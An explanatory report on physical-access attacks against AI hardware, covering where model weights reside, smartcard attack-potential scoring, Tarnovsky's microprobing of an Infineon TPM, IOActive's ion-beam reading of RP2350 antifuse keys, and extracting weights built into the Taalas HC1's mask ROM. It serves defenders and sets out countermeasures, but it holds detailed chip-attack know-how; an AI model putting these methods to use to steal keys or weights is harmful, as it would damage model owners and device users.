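# Physical-Access Attacks on AI Hardware: Chip Opening, Probing, Power and Electromagnetic Measurement, and What They Require

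## Where a model is stored in hardware and the kinds of physical attack

In a physical-access attack on computer hardware, someone who holds a device, or can stand near it, tries to learn what it stores or computes, or to change how it behaves. The attacker may open a chip and photograph its circuits, tap the wires between chips, disturb the power supply at a chosen moment, or record the current the chip draws and the radio waves it gives off. Pay-television companies were early targets. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) reported that since about 1994 pirates had reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor in European pay-TV systems and had sold clone cards that decrypted the channels without payment to the broadcaster.

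The same methods work on the hardware that runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, which here means neural networks. A model's architecture is the kinds, sizes and order of its layers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A large model is expensive to train, but its weights can be copied almost as easily as any other large file. A company that sells the use of a model without publishing it therefore has to guard the weights on every device that stores them, including phones, cars and rented servers that other people can touch.

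### The path of the weights

Between uses, the weights are a file on a disk or in flash memory, and encryption is most common at this stage. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), organisations often encrypt data in storage and on the network but leave it unencrypted in memory while a program uses it. Stored data can be less secure on small devices, since many keep it in a separate flash chip that anyone with the circuit board can read.

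To run the model, the machine copies the weights into working memory. In a server, they go first to DDR modules, the replaceable memory boards that plug into sockets near the main processor. An ordinary server holds them there in plaintext (unencrypted). Some servers have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature meant to shield a program's data even from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which Intel's TEE encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the host operating system never has. Researchers have defeated this type of encryption by attaching a tap to the memory module, in an attack called TEE.fail.

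Large models mostly run on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), so the weights next cross a link called PCIe from the main processor to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, treats that link as open to snooping and tampering. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the traffic. In its older form, software encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Newer hardware can encrypt the link itself.

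An accelerator stores the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor die in one package. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a circuit, and the package is the casing and wiring around it. HBM's placement affects probing because the lines to it never leave the package, whereas the lines to a DDR module run through a socket.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, do not encrypt HBM, and published accounts disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, does. On Hopper, according to an article in ACM Queue, firewalls block outside access to a protected region of HBM, and the GPU works on the data in that region at full speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the Blackwell B100 encrypts its HBM, but no cloud provider then offered that chip in confidential mode, so the study could not measure it. *CloakLM*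 (2026) says both generations hold the weights in HBM as plaintext behind access control, because a GPU reads them on every pass through the network and encrypting each read would slow it too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* describes Blackwell's GPU memory as protected but mentions encryption only for the processor's memory and for the links, which is consistent with either account.

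NVIDIA's documents do not fully settle whether HBM is encrypted. NVIDIA's release notes state that one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts the traffic to its external video memory. That weakens the argument from cost, although this card does not use HBM. For the newer Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection of memory and register states without naming the method. A cautious defender would assume that HBM holds plaintext and that only the package protects it from a person with tools.

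Memory can keep its contents for some time after the power is cut. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) raises the possibility of a cold boot attack on GPUs, in which an attacker cools the memory so that it keeps its contents through a reset and then reads them out. Sergei Skorobogatov's Cambridge lecture *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2014) gave results for eight small samples of static RAM, the type of memory that processors use on the die. Without power, they kept data for between a tenth of a second and ten seconds at room temperature, and for between ten seconds and ten hours at −50 °C.

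The last stage is the processor die. Weights stream from HBM into on-chip memory and then into registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic circuits. A large model does not fit on the die, so each part of it stays only briefly. The weights are in plaintext here, even in confidential mode and no matter how well the earlier stages encrypt them, because an ordinary multiplier needs the actual number. (Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted numbers, avoids this but requires much more computation.) The chip draws current while it handles the plaintext weights. A few chips skip most of this path. The Taalas HC1, for example, has its model's weights fixed in its wiring.

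### What an attacker may take

An attacker at one of these stages may be after a cryptographic key, the architecture, the weights, or the inputs that users send to the model. The differences in size are enormous. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, occupies

70,000,000,000 × 8 bits = 560,000,000,000 bits = 70 GB,

which is about 2.2 billion times as much. Suppose that some measurement yields one correct bit per second. It would deliver the key in a little over four minutes and the weights in about 17,700 years.

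If the key decrypts the file of weights, the short measurement is enough, provided the attacker can also get the encrypted file. Getting the file is often easier than getting the key, because people store and send encrypted files on the assumption that a thief can't use them. A second kind of key signs attestations, which are statements from the hardware about what it is and what software it runs. NVIDIA describes a procedure in which a server must provide an attestation before it receives the key that decrypts the model. Someone who extracted the signing key from a chip could forge the attestation and have the model's key delivered.

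The architecture is less valuable to an attacker than the weights. It may consist of only a few dozen settings, and nobody can run a model from the architecture alone. But a competitor can learn from it what to train, and an attacker can use it to arrange any weights recovered later. Stealing inputs, such as prompts or medical images, harms users rather than the model's owner. Inputs are also harder to measure in that a user's prompt may pass through the chip only once. Keys and weights stay the same from run to run, so an attacker can record the same computation thousands of times and average out the noise.

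Researchers have studied these targets unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 peer-reviewed works on models that run on phones and other edge devices. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, chiefly the model itself, compared with half of the defence papers. The review also cites an earlier survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, which found that those chips lack the computing power for strong countermeasures such as masking (mixing random values into a computation to hide the real ones).

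### Non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive attacks

Kömmerling and Kuhn sorted attacks on smartcards into microprobing, software attacks, eavesdropping and fault generation. Microprobing means placing fine needles on the wires of the die to read or override the signals. They called it an invasive attack, one that destroys the package and takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. They called the other methods non-invasive because they do not physically damage the card. A non-invasive attack may take a long time to prepare, but the attacker can then usually repeat it within seconds on another card of the same type.

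In October 2001, Skorobogatov argued in *Semi-Invasive Attacks* that this left a large gap, and he defined a class of attack to fill it. A semi-invasive attack removes the package to reach the surface of the die, as an invasive attack does, but it leaves the passivation layer, the die's protective coating, in place and makes no electrical contact with the wires beneath. It uses light, X-rays, lasers or electromagnetic fields instead. The equipment costs far less than a laboratory for invasive attacks.

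Each class includes passive attacks, which observe the chip while it runs or lies on the bench, and active attacks, which alter its behaviour or structure. The table's examples and cost labels come from Skorobogatov's lecture.

| Class | Condition of the chip | Passive examples | Active examples | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Package intact | Measuring timing, power use or radiation | Brief disturbances of voltage or clock | Low |
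| Semi-invasive | Die exposed, circuits untouched | Infrared imaging through the back of the die; recording the light it emits | Laser pulses, ultraviolet light, local heating | Affordable |
| Invasive | Circuits contacted or altered | Listening with microprobes; imaging the circuit layer by layer | Forcing signals; cutting and adding wires with a focused ion beam | High |

A focused ion beam (FIB) is a machine that cuts, deposits and images material at the scale of a chip's wires. These definitions concern the chip, not the circuit board, so a tap on the lines between a processor and its memory module counts as non-invasive even if the attacker has to take the server apart to install it.

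Non-invasive attacks are dangerous partly because they are cheap. Kömmerling and Kuhn pointed out that the card's owner may also never notice the theft, and so will not revoke the stolen key. But these attacks usually require detailed knowledge of the processor and its software, while microprobing requires very little. The pirates they observed combined the two methods by taking one card apart to learn how it worked, then using the results to build a cheap non-invasive attack on all the others.

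Kömmerling and Kuhn also distinguished tamper evidence from tamper resistance. Tamper evidence is enough for a bank card, since the bank can revoke the key. Resistance matters where compromising a few devices defeats the whole system, as in copyright enforcement. Model weights are like the copyright case because their owner cannot revoke a stolen copy.

Unlike these attacks, a remote attack does not require the attacker to be near the machine. It arrives over a network or runs as software on the machine. Measuring a side channel, a physical by-product of computing such as timing or power use, can be remote if software on the machine can take the measurement. Picking up radiation from the machine with an antenna in the next room is still a physical attack.

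### Why circuits leak

Most digital chips consist of CMOS gates, in which one set of transistors connects the output to the supply voltage and a complementary set connects it to ground. While the output is steady, one of the two paths is switched off and the gate draws almost no current. Kömmerling and Kuhn explain that when the output changes, both paths briefly conduct and short-circuit the supply, and more current flows to charge or discharge the wire that the gate drives. The current therefore depends on the data, because it varies with the number of bits that change. If eight parallel wires carry 00001111 and the next value is 00001110, one wire switches; if the next value is 11110000, all eight do. In the smartcards of the 1990s, each switching bus line added roughly 0.5 to 1 milliampere, so these two cases differed by several milliamperes at a predictable moment. Counting the changed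 bits gives a simple leakage model, which is a rule that predicts the signal from the data. Correlation analysis uses such a rule to test guesses at a secret against many recordings. The changing current in a wire also produces a changing electromagnetic field around it. A small coil held over one part of the die picks up mostly the field from that part, so a chip that is well protected against power measurement may still leak data through its radiation.

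### What an attack requires

"Physical access" ranges from an hour with a screwdriver to months with an ion beam. Laboratories that certify smartcards under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, use points to score these differences. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the European version of the method. Its *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is a draft revision of a text that the European Commission adopted in January 2024. Each attack receives one score for identification (devising it and showing that it works) and another for exploitation (repeating it on another device from written instructions). The attack's rating is the sum of the two scores.

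Six factors contribute:

- Elapsed time runs from under an hour, at no points, to more than a month, at 5 for identification and 8 for exploitation. In exceptional cases more than four months earns 6 and 10.
- Expertise separates the layman from the proficient person, who can follow existing procedures and manuals, and from the expert, who can adapt or invent an attack. Some attacks need experts in several fields.
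- Knowledge of the target costs nothing if it is public. Design data that only a few individuals may see adds 9 points.
- Access to samples counts the units that the attacker needs, since some attacks succeed only now and then and others destroy the chip. Fewer than ten units cost no points.
- Equipment is standard up to a purchase price of €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke beyond that. A low-end oscilloscope is standard, a microprobing workstation specialised, and a high-end FIB bespoke. Rental can lower the class; even in 1999, according to Kömmerling and Kuhn, companies rented out FIB time for a few hundred dollars an hour.
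- Open samples are units on which the attacker can run any software, bypass protections or choose the secret. Where the manufacturer guards such units closely, needing one adds up to 9 points, for identification only.

A target that can be broken by an attack totaling 15 points or fewer gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the target resists attackers of "basic" potential. The higher bands are "enhanced-basic" (21 to 24), "moderate" (25 to 30) and "high" (31 and over).

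GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), from an industry body that sets specifications for secure chips, uses the same point values and works through some examples. In a simple example, the attacker reads a flash chip on the circuit board, finds the key to the device's encrypted storage, and then fetches that storage over the network through a known software flaw. Devising the attack takes an expert (5 points) up to a month (3) with standard equipment (1), for 9 points. Repeating it takes a proficient person under an hour with standard equipment, which adds 4. The total of 13 is too low to earn the device any rating. Only devising the attack involves physical work, so opening one device can lead to remote attacks on many.

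The table sets this beside GlobalPlatform's figures for two harder attacks, with identification first and exploitation second.

| Factor | Reading external flash | Probing external DRAM | Opening a chip and probing its internal flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 + 0 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
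| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 21 | 30 |

DRAM is the memory on DDR modules. GlobalPlatform adds that DRAM on the processor chip itself takes more preparation to attack, which raises the rating. The same reasoning should apply to HBM inside a GPU's package.

These totals probably overstate how hard it is to attack a device that holds a valuable model. ENISA's rules give no exploitation points if the first phase, identification, already exposes a master key common to every device, because the attacker has no need to repeat the attack. Weights resemble such a key, because every machine that serves a given model holds the same ones. If only identification counts, probing the DRAM falls from 21 points to 11, and opening the chip falls from 30 to 16. GlobalPlatform treats shared secrets the same way. Its most demanding certificate, Level 4, requires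 resistance to attacks of up to 24 points. This normally excludes opening the chip, but the attack is included if it reveals a secret that a whole class of devices shares.

The open-samples factor also adds fewer points to an attack's rating for AI hardware than for smartcards. Some of the strongest side-channel attacks begin on a profiling device, a second unit of the same type on which the attacker learns how known secrets affect the signal. A smartcard maker can keep units with known keys out of circulation, but anyone who buys an accelerator on open sale can load a model with known weights and use it as a profiling device, which adds no points for this factor.

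## Opening a security chip: the Infineon TPM and the RP2350 microcontroller

GlobalPlatform's 30 points for opening a chip and probing its memory are an abstract rating, but two published cases give the months, dollars and ruined chips that real attacks took. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the security consultancy Flylogic, read the secrets of an Infineon security chip by placing needles on its wires while it was running. In 2024 a team at the security company IOActive attacked Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor with memory on the same die). The team polished away most of the wiring above the chip's key memory, then read the memory with the power off.

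### What an open chip reveals

Both attacks began with decapping, which means removing all or part of a chip's package to expose the die. Laboratories that investigate faulty chips do this routinely, and the chip still works afterwards if they do it carefully.

A microscope shows the layout of the bare die, and memories are easy to find because they are large regular grids in an otherwise irregular pattern. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the IOActive team found the key memory of the RP2350. The team knew that this memory used 24-bit words and matched it to an unfamiliar array in one corner that had 24 columns, but they had not yet read any of the key bits.

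Layout alone rarely reveals data, because most memories store a bit as a charge, a voltage or a defect too small to see. Some older chips, however, store settings in metal links on the top layer, which the factory cuts with a laser, and an attacker can read those with an ordinary optical microscope. To learn more, an attacker has to go further into the chip.

| Step | What the attacker gains | Condition of the chip |
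|---|---|---|
| Decapping | The layout, including the position of the memories | Can still run |
| Delayering (removing the wiring layer by layer) | A map of the connections, and any data stored as visible shapes | Destroyed |
| Microprobing | The signals on chosen internal wires | Must run |
| Circuit editing with a focused ion beam | Altered wiring, such as a bypassed alarm or a new contact point | Can still run |
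| Charge-contrast imaging | The state of individual memory cells | Unpowered, and soon destroyed |

Delayering can directly read some memories, such as read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes in the wiring. More often, attackers delayer a few spare chips to map the circuitry, then use the map to attack an intact one.

### Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores cryptographic keys, including the keys that Microsoft's BitLocker uses to encrypt a disk. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, the market researcher IDC estimated that as many as 100 million computers had one. Tarnovsky attacked a chip in the SLE 66 family, which Infineon sold for TPMs, satellite television equipment and Xbox 360 accessories. He presented the attack at the Black Hat conference near Washington on 2 February 2010.

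The Infineon TPM encrypted its memories, so a needle on the wires beside them would have picked up only ciphertext. But an ordinary processor cannot execute encrypted instructions, so instructions and data have to travel in plaintext on wires somewhere near its core, as weights do in an accelerator. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) outlined a plan to find those wires and probe them.

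According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each, stripped them layer by layer, photographed every layer, and stacked the pictures in Photoshop to plan a route down through an intact chip.

The first obstacle on that route was a mesh of microscopic wires covering the die. Infineon (2005) had advertised that its TPM sent a continuous stream of random data through such a shield. The chip disables itself if an attacker breaks one of the mesh's circuits. Tarnovsky worked out which lines belonged to which circuit and bridged them, so that each circuit stayed complete when he cut part of it away. He could then reach the layers beneath through holes 3 micrometres across. The chip also had light sensors, which can detect that someone has removed the package, and its software contained traps.

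With the needles in place, he recorded instructions and data as they passed. He said he could obtain every key on the chip and had copied almost all of a TPM's code, as well as data from the Xbox licensing chip.

Most reports say the work took six months, but *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) says about nine. Redmondmag reported that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, while *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010), an article from the news site The H, gives that figure as the price of the laboratory equipment. Electron microscope time cost $350 an hour. Tarnovsky told Wilson only that he had gone through many chips and needles.

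The sources agree that attacking a second chip of the same type takes far less work than attacking the first. Once Tarnovsky had the method, he needed six or seven hours to reach the data in another chip. He attributed most of the delay on the first chip to his own learning rather than to the vendor's defences.

### Infineon's response

By Tarnovsky's account, Infineon first told him that the attack was impossible, then stopped responding when he sent a video. Publicly, Infineon said it had known during testing that such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it too demanding to affect many users. Joerg Borchert, a vice president, called the risk "manageable" and pointed out that the attacker compromises only one computer. Peter Laackmann, a senior product security manager, told heise Security that Infineon's own researchers had apparently carried out the attack some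 time before. He added that the product family was obsolete, although The H noted that few devices yet used its successor.

Borchert's argument is reasonable for a stolen laptop, whose TPM protects that laptop's disk, but it does not help where many chips contain the same secret. Tarnovsky and Nohl make this point in *Reviving smart card analysis* with a payment system that uses the same type of chip in cards and terminals. A thief who has a card's keys can clone that card, but a thief who has a terminal's keys may be able to clone every card.

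The successor, the SLE 78 family, encrypts data on the internal bus as well. Laackmann said that its design, called Integrity Guard, aimed to avoid processing plaintext at all. The design uses two processor cores with error detection in hardware. According to the industry association Silicon Saxony, Infineon still builds its security controllers on the same principles more than 15 years later.

Tarnovsky and Nohl described this change as part of a longer contest between manufacturers and attackers. Manufacturers first encrypted the memories. Attackers then probed the wires just after the decryption circuit, so manufacturers moved decryption into the processor core, and attackers began to search the core for unencrypted wires. The next step would be a processor that encrypts everything, which the researchers' slide marked "possible?". They also pointed out that a mesh hinders probing with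 needles but does not stop someone from photographing a dismantled chip.

### Reading the RP2350's memory with an ion beam

The RP2350 sells for about a dollar. It loads its program from a separate flash chip, so a manufacturer who wants to keep the program secret encrypts it and stores the decryption key in 8 kilobytes of one-time-programmable memory on the die. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could retrieve a 128-bit secret from that memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025 it announced four valid entries in *Security through transparency* and paid the full prize for each. Three entries disturbed a running chip by manipulating its supply voltage or using a laser, and the fourth, from IOActive, read the memory cells directly.

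Those cells are antifuses, which start as insulators and become conductors, the reverse of an ordinary fuse. Each has two conductors separated by an insulator, which in modern designs is only about a nanometre thick. A high voltage permanently ruptures the insulator, connecting the two conductors and changing the cell from 0 to 1.

A scanning electron microscope cannot resolve a rupture this small. A transmission electron microscope can, but each sample takes about a day to prepare and image, and a commercial laboratory quoted the team slightly over $3,000 for one. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. Vendors had therefore advertised antifuses as practically unreadable, and Skorobogatov had described them as extremely secure.

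The team's method, passive voltage contrast, detects the rupture indirectly, through its electrical effect. A focused ion beam sweeps positively charged ions across the exposed surface, leaving the same charge on every spot. Each impact also knocks slow electrons loose, and a detector collects them to form an image. A metal contact that can't drain its positive charge pulls the electrons back and looks dark, while one that can drain it looks bright because more electrons reach the detector.

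In the RP2350's memory, that path depends on the stored bit. Each cell has a transistor that acts as a switch, and the beam's charge turns it partly on. If the antifuse has ruptured, charge drains from the cell's contact, which looks bright and means 1, while an intact insulator leaves the contact charged and dark, which means 0. The team had predicted the reverse and revised its explanation after seeing the images. The two shades differed by more than 100 grey levels, enough for software to read the bits automatically. An electron beam doesn't work here because its negative charge keeps the transistors off, so all the contacts look alike.

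### What the image could not separate

Two cells share each contact. The contact appears bright if either cell's antifuse has ruptured, so the image shows the logical OR of the two bits. A dark contact means 00, but a bright one may mean 01, 10 or 11, and the team could not tell these apart.

How much this protects a key depends on what its neighbours contain. Suppose that a random 128-bit key shares its contacts with 128 other random bits. On average 32 contacts will be dark, and the attacker knows that those key bits are 0. Each of the remaining 96 key bits is 1 with probability two-thirds, which leaves

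96 × 0.918 ≈ 88 bits of uncertainty,

far too much to search. But if the neighbouring cells are blank, the OR is simply the key. Zonenberg and colleagues think this very likely in real products, because the chip sets access permissions for a page of 64 words at a time, and a designer may well put one key in a page and leave the rest empty.

Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" the extraction of data. The word "almost" is fair for reading a full memory, but less so for reading a key stored on its own. In slides from August 2025, Zonenberg and colleagues reported that their first attempt to separate the pairs, by grounding half of the control lines, had failed, and they had not had time to try again.

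This attack took much less effort than Tarnovsky's. The team worked out where each bit was stored in about three days, using two test chips programmed with known patterns. An area storing 4,096 bits, which yields 2,048 OR values, then took about an hour at the microscope, not counting the earlier polishing. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that a skilled newcomer would need one to two weeks to prepare, then one to two days for each target chip. An ion beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator.

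In principle, the attack requires only one target chip, but it can ruin that chip. IOActive calls that risk small, while Raspberry Pi's datasheet calls it moderate. The memory is easily damaged. In one test, a different way of thinning the chip set every antifuse in the array to 1.

### How the maker answered, and which defences help

Raspberry Pi's immediate advice was to store every secret bit together with its opposite, so that each pair contains 01 or 10. Every contact is then bright and the image reveals nothing, but this halves the usable space. The company also suggested storing a larger block of such data and hashing it to obtain the key, in case a future attack can read the two bits of a pair separately. An attacker who misses some of the block would not get even a partly correct key, because the hash depends on all of its input.

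Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, in mid-2025. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision fixed the flaws behind the other attacks but not the one behind the ion beam attack, which is in the memory array itself. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists fixes for every published attack except the ion beam attack. Raspberry Pi's later guidance, *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025), repeats the advice on opposite bits and recommends a different key for every device. It also describes antifuses as storing charge, like flash memory, without a structural change. This conflicts with IOActive's account of a ruptured insulator, which explains the images better.

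IOActive's team extends the idea of spreading a secret out by scattering a key over many words, which the chip combines to recover it. An attacker who must isolate one control line at a time then has to repeat delicate work for each line. The aim is to force edits to nearly all of the 2,048 lines. The team considers encrypting the stored data a proper fix, but it requires a new chip design. The decryption circuit would sit among millions of similar gates, where it is much harder to find than a memory. However, if that circuit's key is the same in every chip, one successful search exposes it for all of them.

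Meshes, light sensors and software traps work only while the chip has power. They slowed Tarnovsky's attack because he needed a powered chip, but they would not have stopped IOActive, whose attack worked without power. Memory that stores keys needs protection against attacks on both powered and unpowered chips.

One candidate is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which Tarnovsky and Nohl mention as a place to keep a memory key. A PUF derives the key from accidental differences between chips, such as whether each static memory cell tends to start up as 0 or 1. The chip regenerates the key each time it starts, so an unpowered chip holds no stored copy to image. While the chip is running, the key is on its wires like any other key, and the mesh and sensors have to protect it.

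The other candidate is to keep the key in powered memory and erase it at the first sign of intrusion. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the IBM 4758, a bank security module that worked this way. Its circuitry was wrapped in a membrane containing four overlapping zigzag conductors, embedded in a chemically similar material to make them hard to find. Anderson and his students spent years on the module and never found a way to attack its hardware, though they found flaws in the banking software that ran on it. The drawback of this design is false alarms. Cold memory keeps its contents longer, so a device may treat freezing as an attack, but an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C. Security modules that the group bought on eBay no longer worked when they arrived.

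### From these chips to a data-centre accelerator

IOActive's method needs data that survives without power. An accelerator's weights sit in HBM and on-chip memory, which lose their contents long before anyone could polish and image a die. Chips with their weights built into the wiring are an exception. To take weights from an ordinary accelerator, an attacker would have to read signals from the chip while it runs, as Tarnovsky did, and almost everything about the hardware makes that harder than it was on the Infineon TPM.

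Tarnovsky's slides describe chips with features somewhat below 220 nanometres, and the RP2350 is a 40-nanometre design. Manufacturers make leading accelerators on processes they label 4 nanometres or less. The label no longer gives the size of any one part, but the finest wires are only a few tens of nanometres apart, so one of Tarnovsky's 3-micrometre holes would cut through dozens of them. Laboratories have needles fine enough for this scale, and measure single transistors with tips between 5 and 35 nanometres in radius. They typically use two to eight needles at once, often inside the vacuum chamber of an electron microscope, on a chip that has had its upper layers removed and is not running a neural network.

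An accelerator die is also harder to probe because it is a flip chip, soldered face down, so removing the lid exposes the bare back of the silicon while the wires lie underneath. Lifting the die to reach them disconnects it from its power and memory. An attacker can thin the silicon and go in through the back, which avoids any mesh on the front but reaches the transistors before the wires. Some laser attacks use the exposed back.

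The links to HBM are no easier to reach. They run beneath the dies, inside the package, and five stacks of the kind on NVIDIA's H100 have 5,120 data lines in total. The same weights cross these lines on every run, so an attacker with eight needles could in principle record eight lines at a time, but recording them all would take 640 successful placements. An H100 can also draw 700 watts, and the heat leaves through the same exposed back that the attacker wants to open. Running the chip slowly would reduce the heat, but the attacker would still have to cool the chip around the hole.

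An attacker who extracts a device key instead of the weights avoids most of these difficulties. A chip that can prove its identity after a power cut must have the key, or the means to rebuild it, in a permanent structure. If that structure is a fuse or antifuse memory, the attacker can switch off the accelerator, lift the die and turn it over, so heat and stacked memory no longer matter. The key is also far smaller than the weights, which matters even more. At IOActive's rate of 2,048 values an hour, reading 70 GB of weights would take about 31,000 years, even if they were stored in antifuses.

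Reading such a key would still be harder than reading one from the RP2350. IOActive expects its technique to apply broadly to antifuses, but when it announced the attack it had not tested other vendors' designs or other process generations. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, roughly 150 times the area of the RP2350's. Practice samples cost thousands of dollars instead of pennies, though broken ones would be enough for learning the layout. IOActive also found the position of each bit by programming its own patterns, which the buyer of an accelerator may be unable to do.

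An attacker who steals the attestation key of a single accelerator could obtain the whole model. Giving each device its own key, as is usually advised, therefore limits the damage less than it does for microcontrollers, where one stolen key exposes only one device.

The attack destroys the accelerator and takes days or weeks, so the model's owner can defend against it by keeping a list of the devices allowed to receive keys and removing any that disappear from their racks. The owner also has to remove failed units, since a dishonest operator could report a stolen accelerator as broken.

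## Reading weights built into a chip: the Taalas HC1

In February 2026 Taalas, a Toronto startup, showed the HC1, a chip that runs a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The factory builds the model's 8 billion weights into the silicon, so they stay there when the power goes off, unlike the weights on an ordinary accelerator.

The HC1 stores its weights in mask read-only memory (mask ROM). The contents of this memory are fixed during manufacture by the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer of a circuit. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process. The die has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a factory can print in one piece. To build in another model, Taalas changes two layers of metal wiring. The chip has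 more than 100 layers in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into hardware.

The HC1 is designed for speed. It multiplies by each weight where that weight is stored, instead of fetching it from memory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best rival.

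The chip has rewritable static RAM for the model's working record of a conversation and for adapters. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a finished model to a particular task. A customer can load a new adapter but cannot change the 8 billion weights built into the chip.

Taalas keeps the circuit secret, and its public descriptions do not quite agree. Bajic writes that the HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which somewhat reduces quality, but he told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store four bits and also do the multiplication. He may have meant the next generation, which uses a standard 4-bit format.

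Researchers have also designed chips that hold a whole neural network in on-chip ROM, often with a little static RAM for flexibility, as Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe in *FSDB*.

### What the HC1 contains, and what a later chip might

Nobody has a reason to steal the weights in the HC1, because they come from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta publishes for anyone to download. Bajic says this availability was part of why Taalas chose the model. Taalas also rounded the weights heavily, so a thief who read them from the chip would get a worse copy than the free one.

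Stealing the weights matters only if a company builds in a model that it keeps private. The Next Platform wrote that it was easy to imagine OpenAI or Anthropic ordering such chips. Taalas now belongs to AMD, a much larger company. AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, and it completed the purchase on 17 November. Citing AMD's quarterly report, the Korean article *AMD Completes 3.8 Trillion Won Acquisition of Taalas* (Park, 2026) gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD's August announcement gave no product name or date for a hardwired chip.

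### From photographs to numbers

A ROM is a grid of cells, with one cell wherever a horizontal word line crosses a vertical bit line. In the most common arrangement, each cell has a transistor, and the factory stores a bit by either connecting that transistor or leaving the connection out. The chip switches on one word line at a time, and each connected transistor along that line pulls its bit line down to ground, while unconnected ones have no effect.

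Whether a photograph shows the bit depends on how the factory made the connection. *Memory addressing / mask ROM*, a university lecture on hardware reverse engineering, covers the main types. In a via ROM, the factory includes or omits a via, the small vertical plug of metal that joins a transistor to the wiring above. In a metal ROM, a short wire bypasses the transistor. In an active-area ROM, the factory leaves a gap in the transistor's silicon channel. All three are visible shapes once an attacker has stripped away the layers above them.

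An implant ROM stores data using impurities that the factory adds to shift the voltage at which a transistor switches. The impurities don't show under an optical microscope, which gives some protection, but a chemical treatment or a scanning probe can still reveal them.

The HC1 probably stores its weights in visible form. If Taalas changes only two metal layers between one model and the next, the models must differ in those layers' wires or in the connections the wires make.

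*Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction* (Lanieri, 2019) describes such an extraction on a commercial high-security chip whose name and maker are confidential. Lanieri did the work during a six-month internship at Texplained, a French hardware security company.

For this kind of extraction, the analyst first grinds down one chip from the side, destroying it, to see how many layers it has and how thick they are. On further chips, the analyst exposes one layer at a time and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope, because an optical microscope cannot resolve the individual connections. Removing the layers evenly is difficult, and the edges of the chip tend to wear down first. Stopping too early leaves the wanted layer covered, while going too far destroys it. Lanieri explains that every chip design needs its own combination of methods, found by trial and error, so an attacker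 should expect to ruin several chips.

The microscope captures only a small area at a time. Lanieri straightened the skewed images, joined them into a map of the whole ROM, and used image-processing software to read each cell as a bit.

At that point the attacker has a large grid of bits but does not know how to read it. The picture does not show whether a connection means 1 or 0. Designers also interleave several words in one row, number the rows from the top or the bottom, and divide the memory into banks. The lecture suggests either tracing the circuit that selects the rows and columns or trying different arrangements until the result makes sense.

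Lanieri's thesis describes tracing the circuit in the photographs to rebuild the ROM's control logic, combining that logic with the extracted bits in a simulator, and feeding in every address in order. The simulated ROM output its contents in the order the real chip's processor would have received them.

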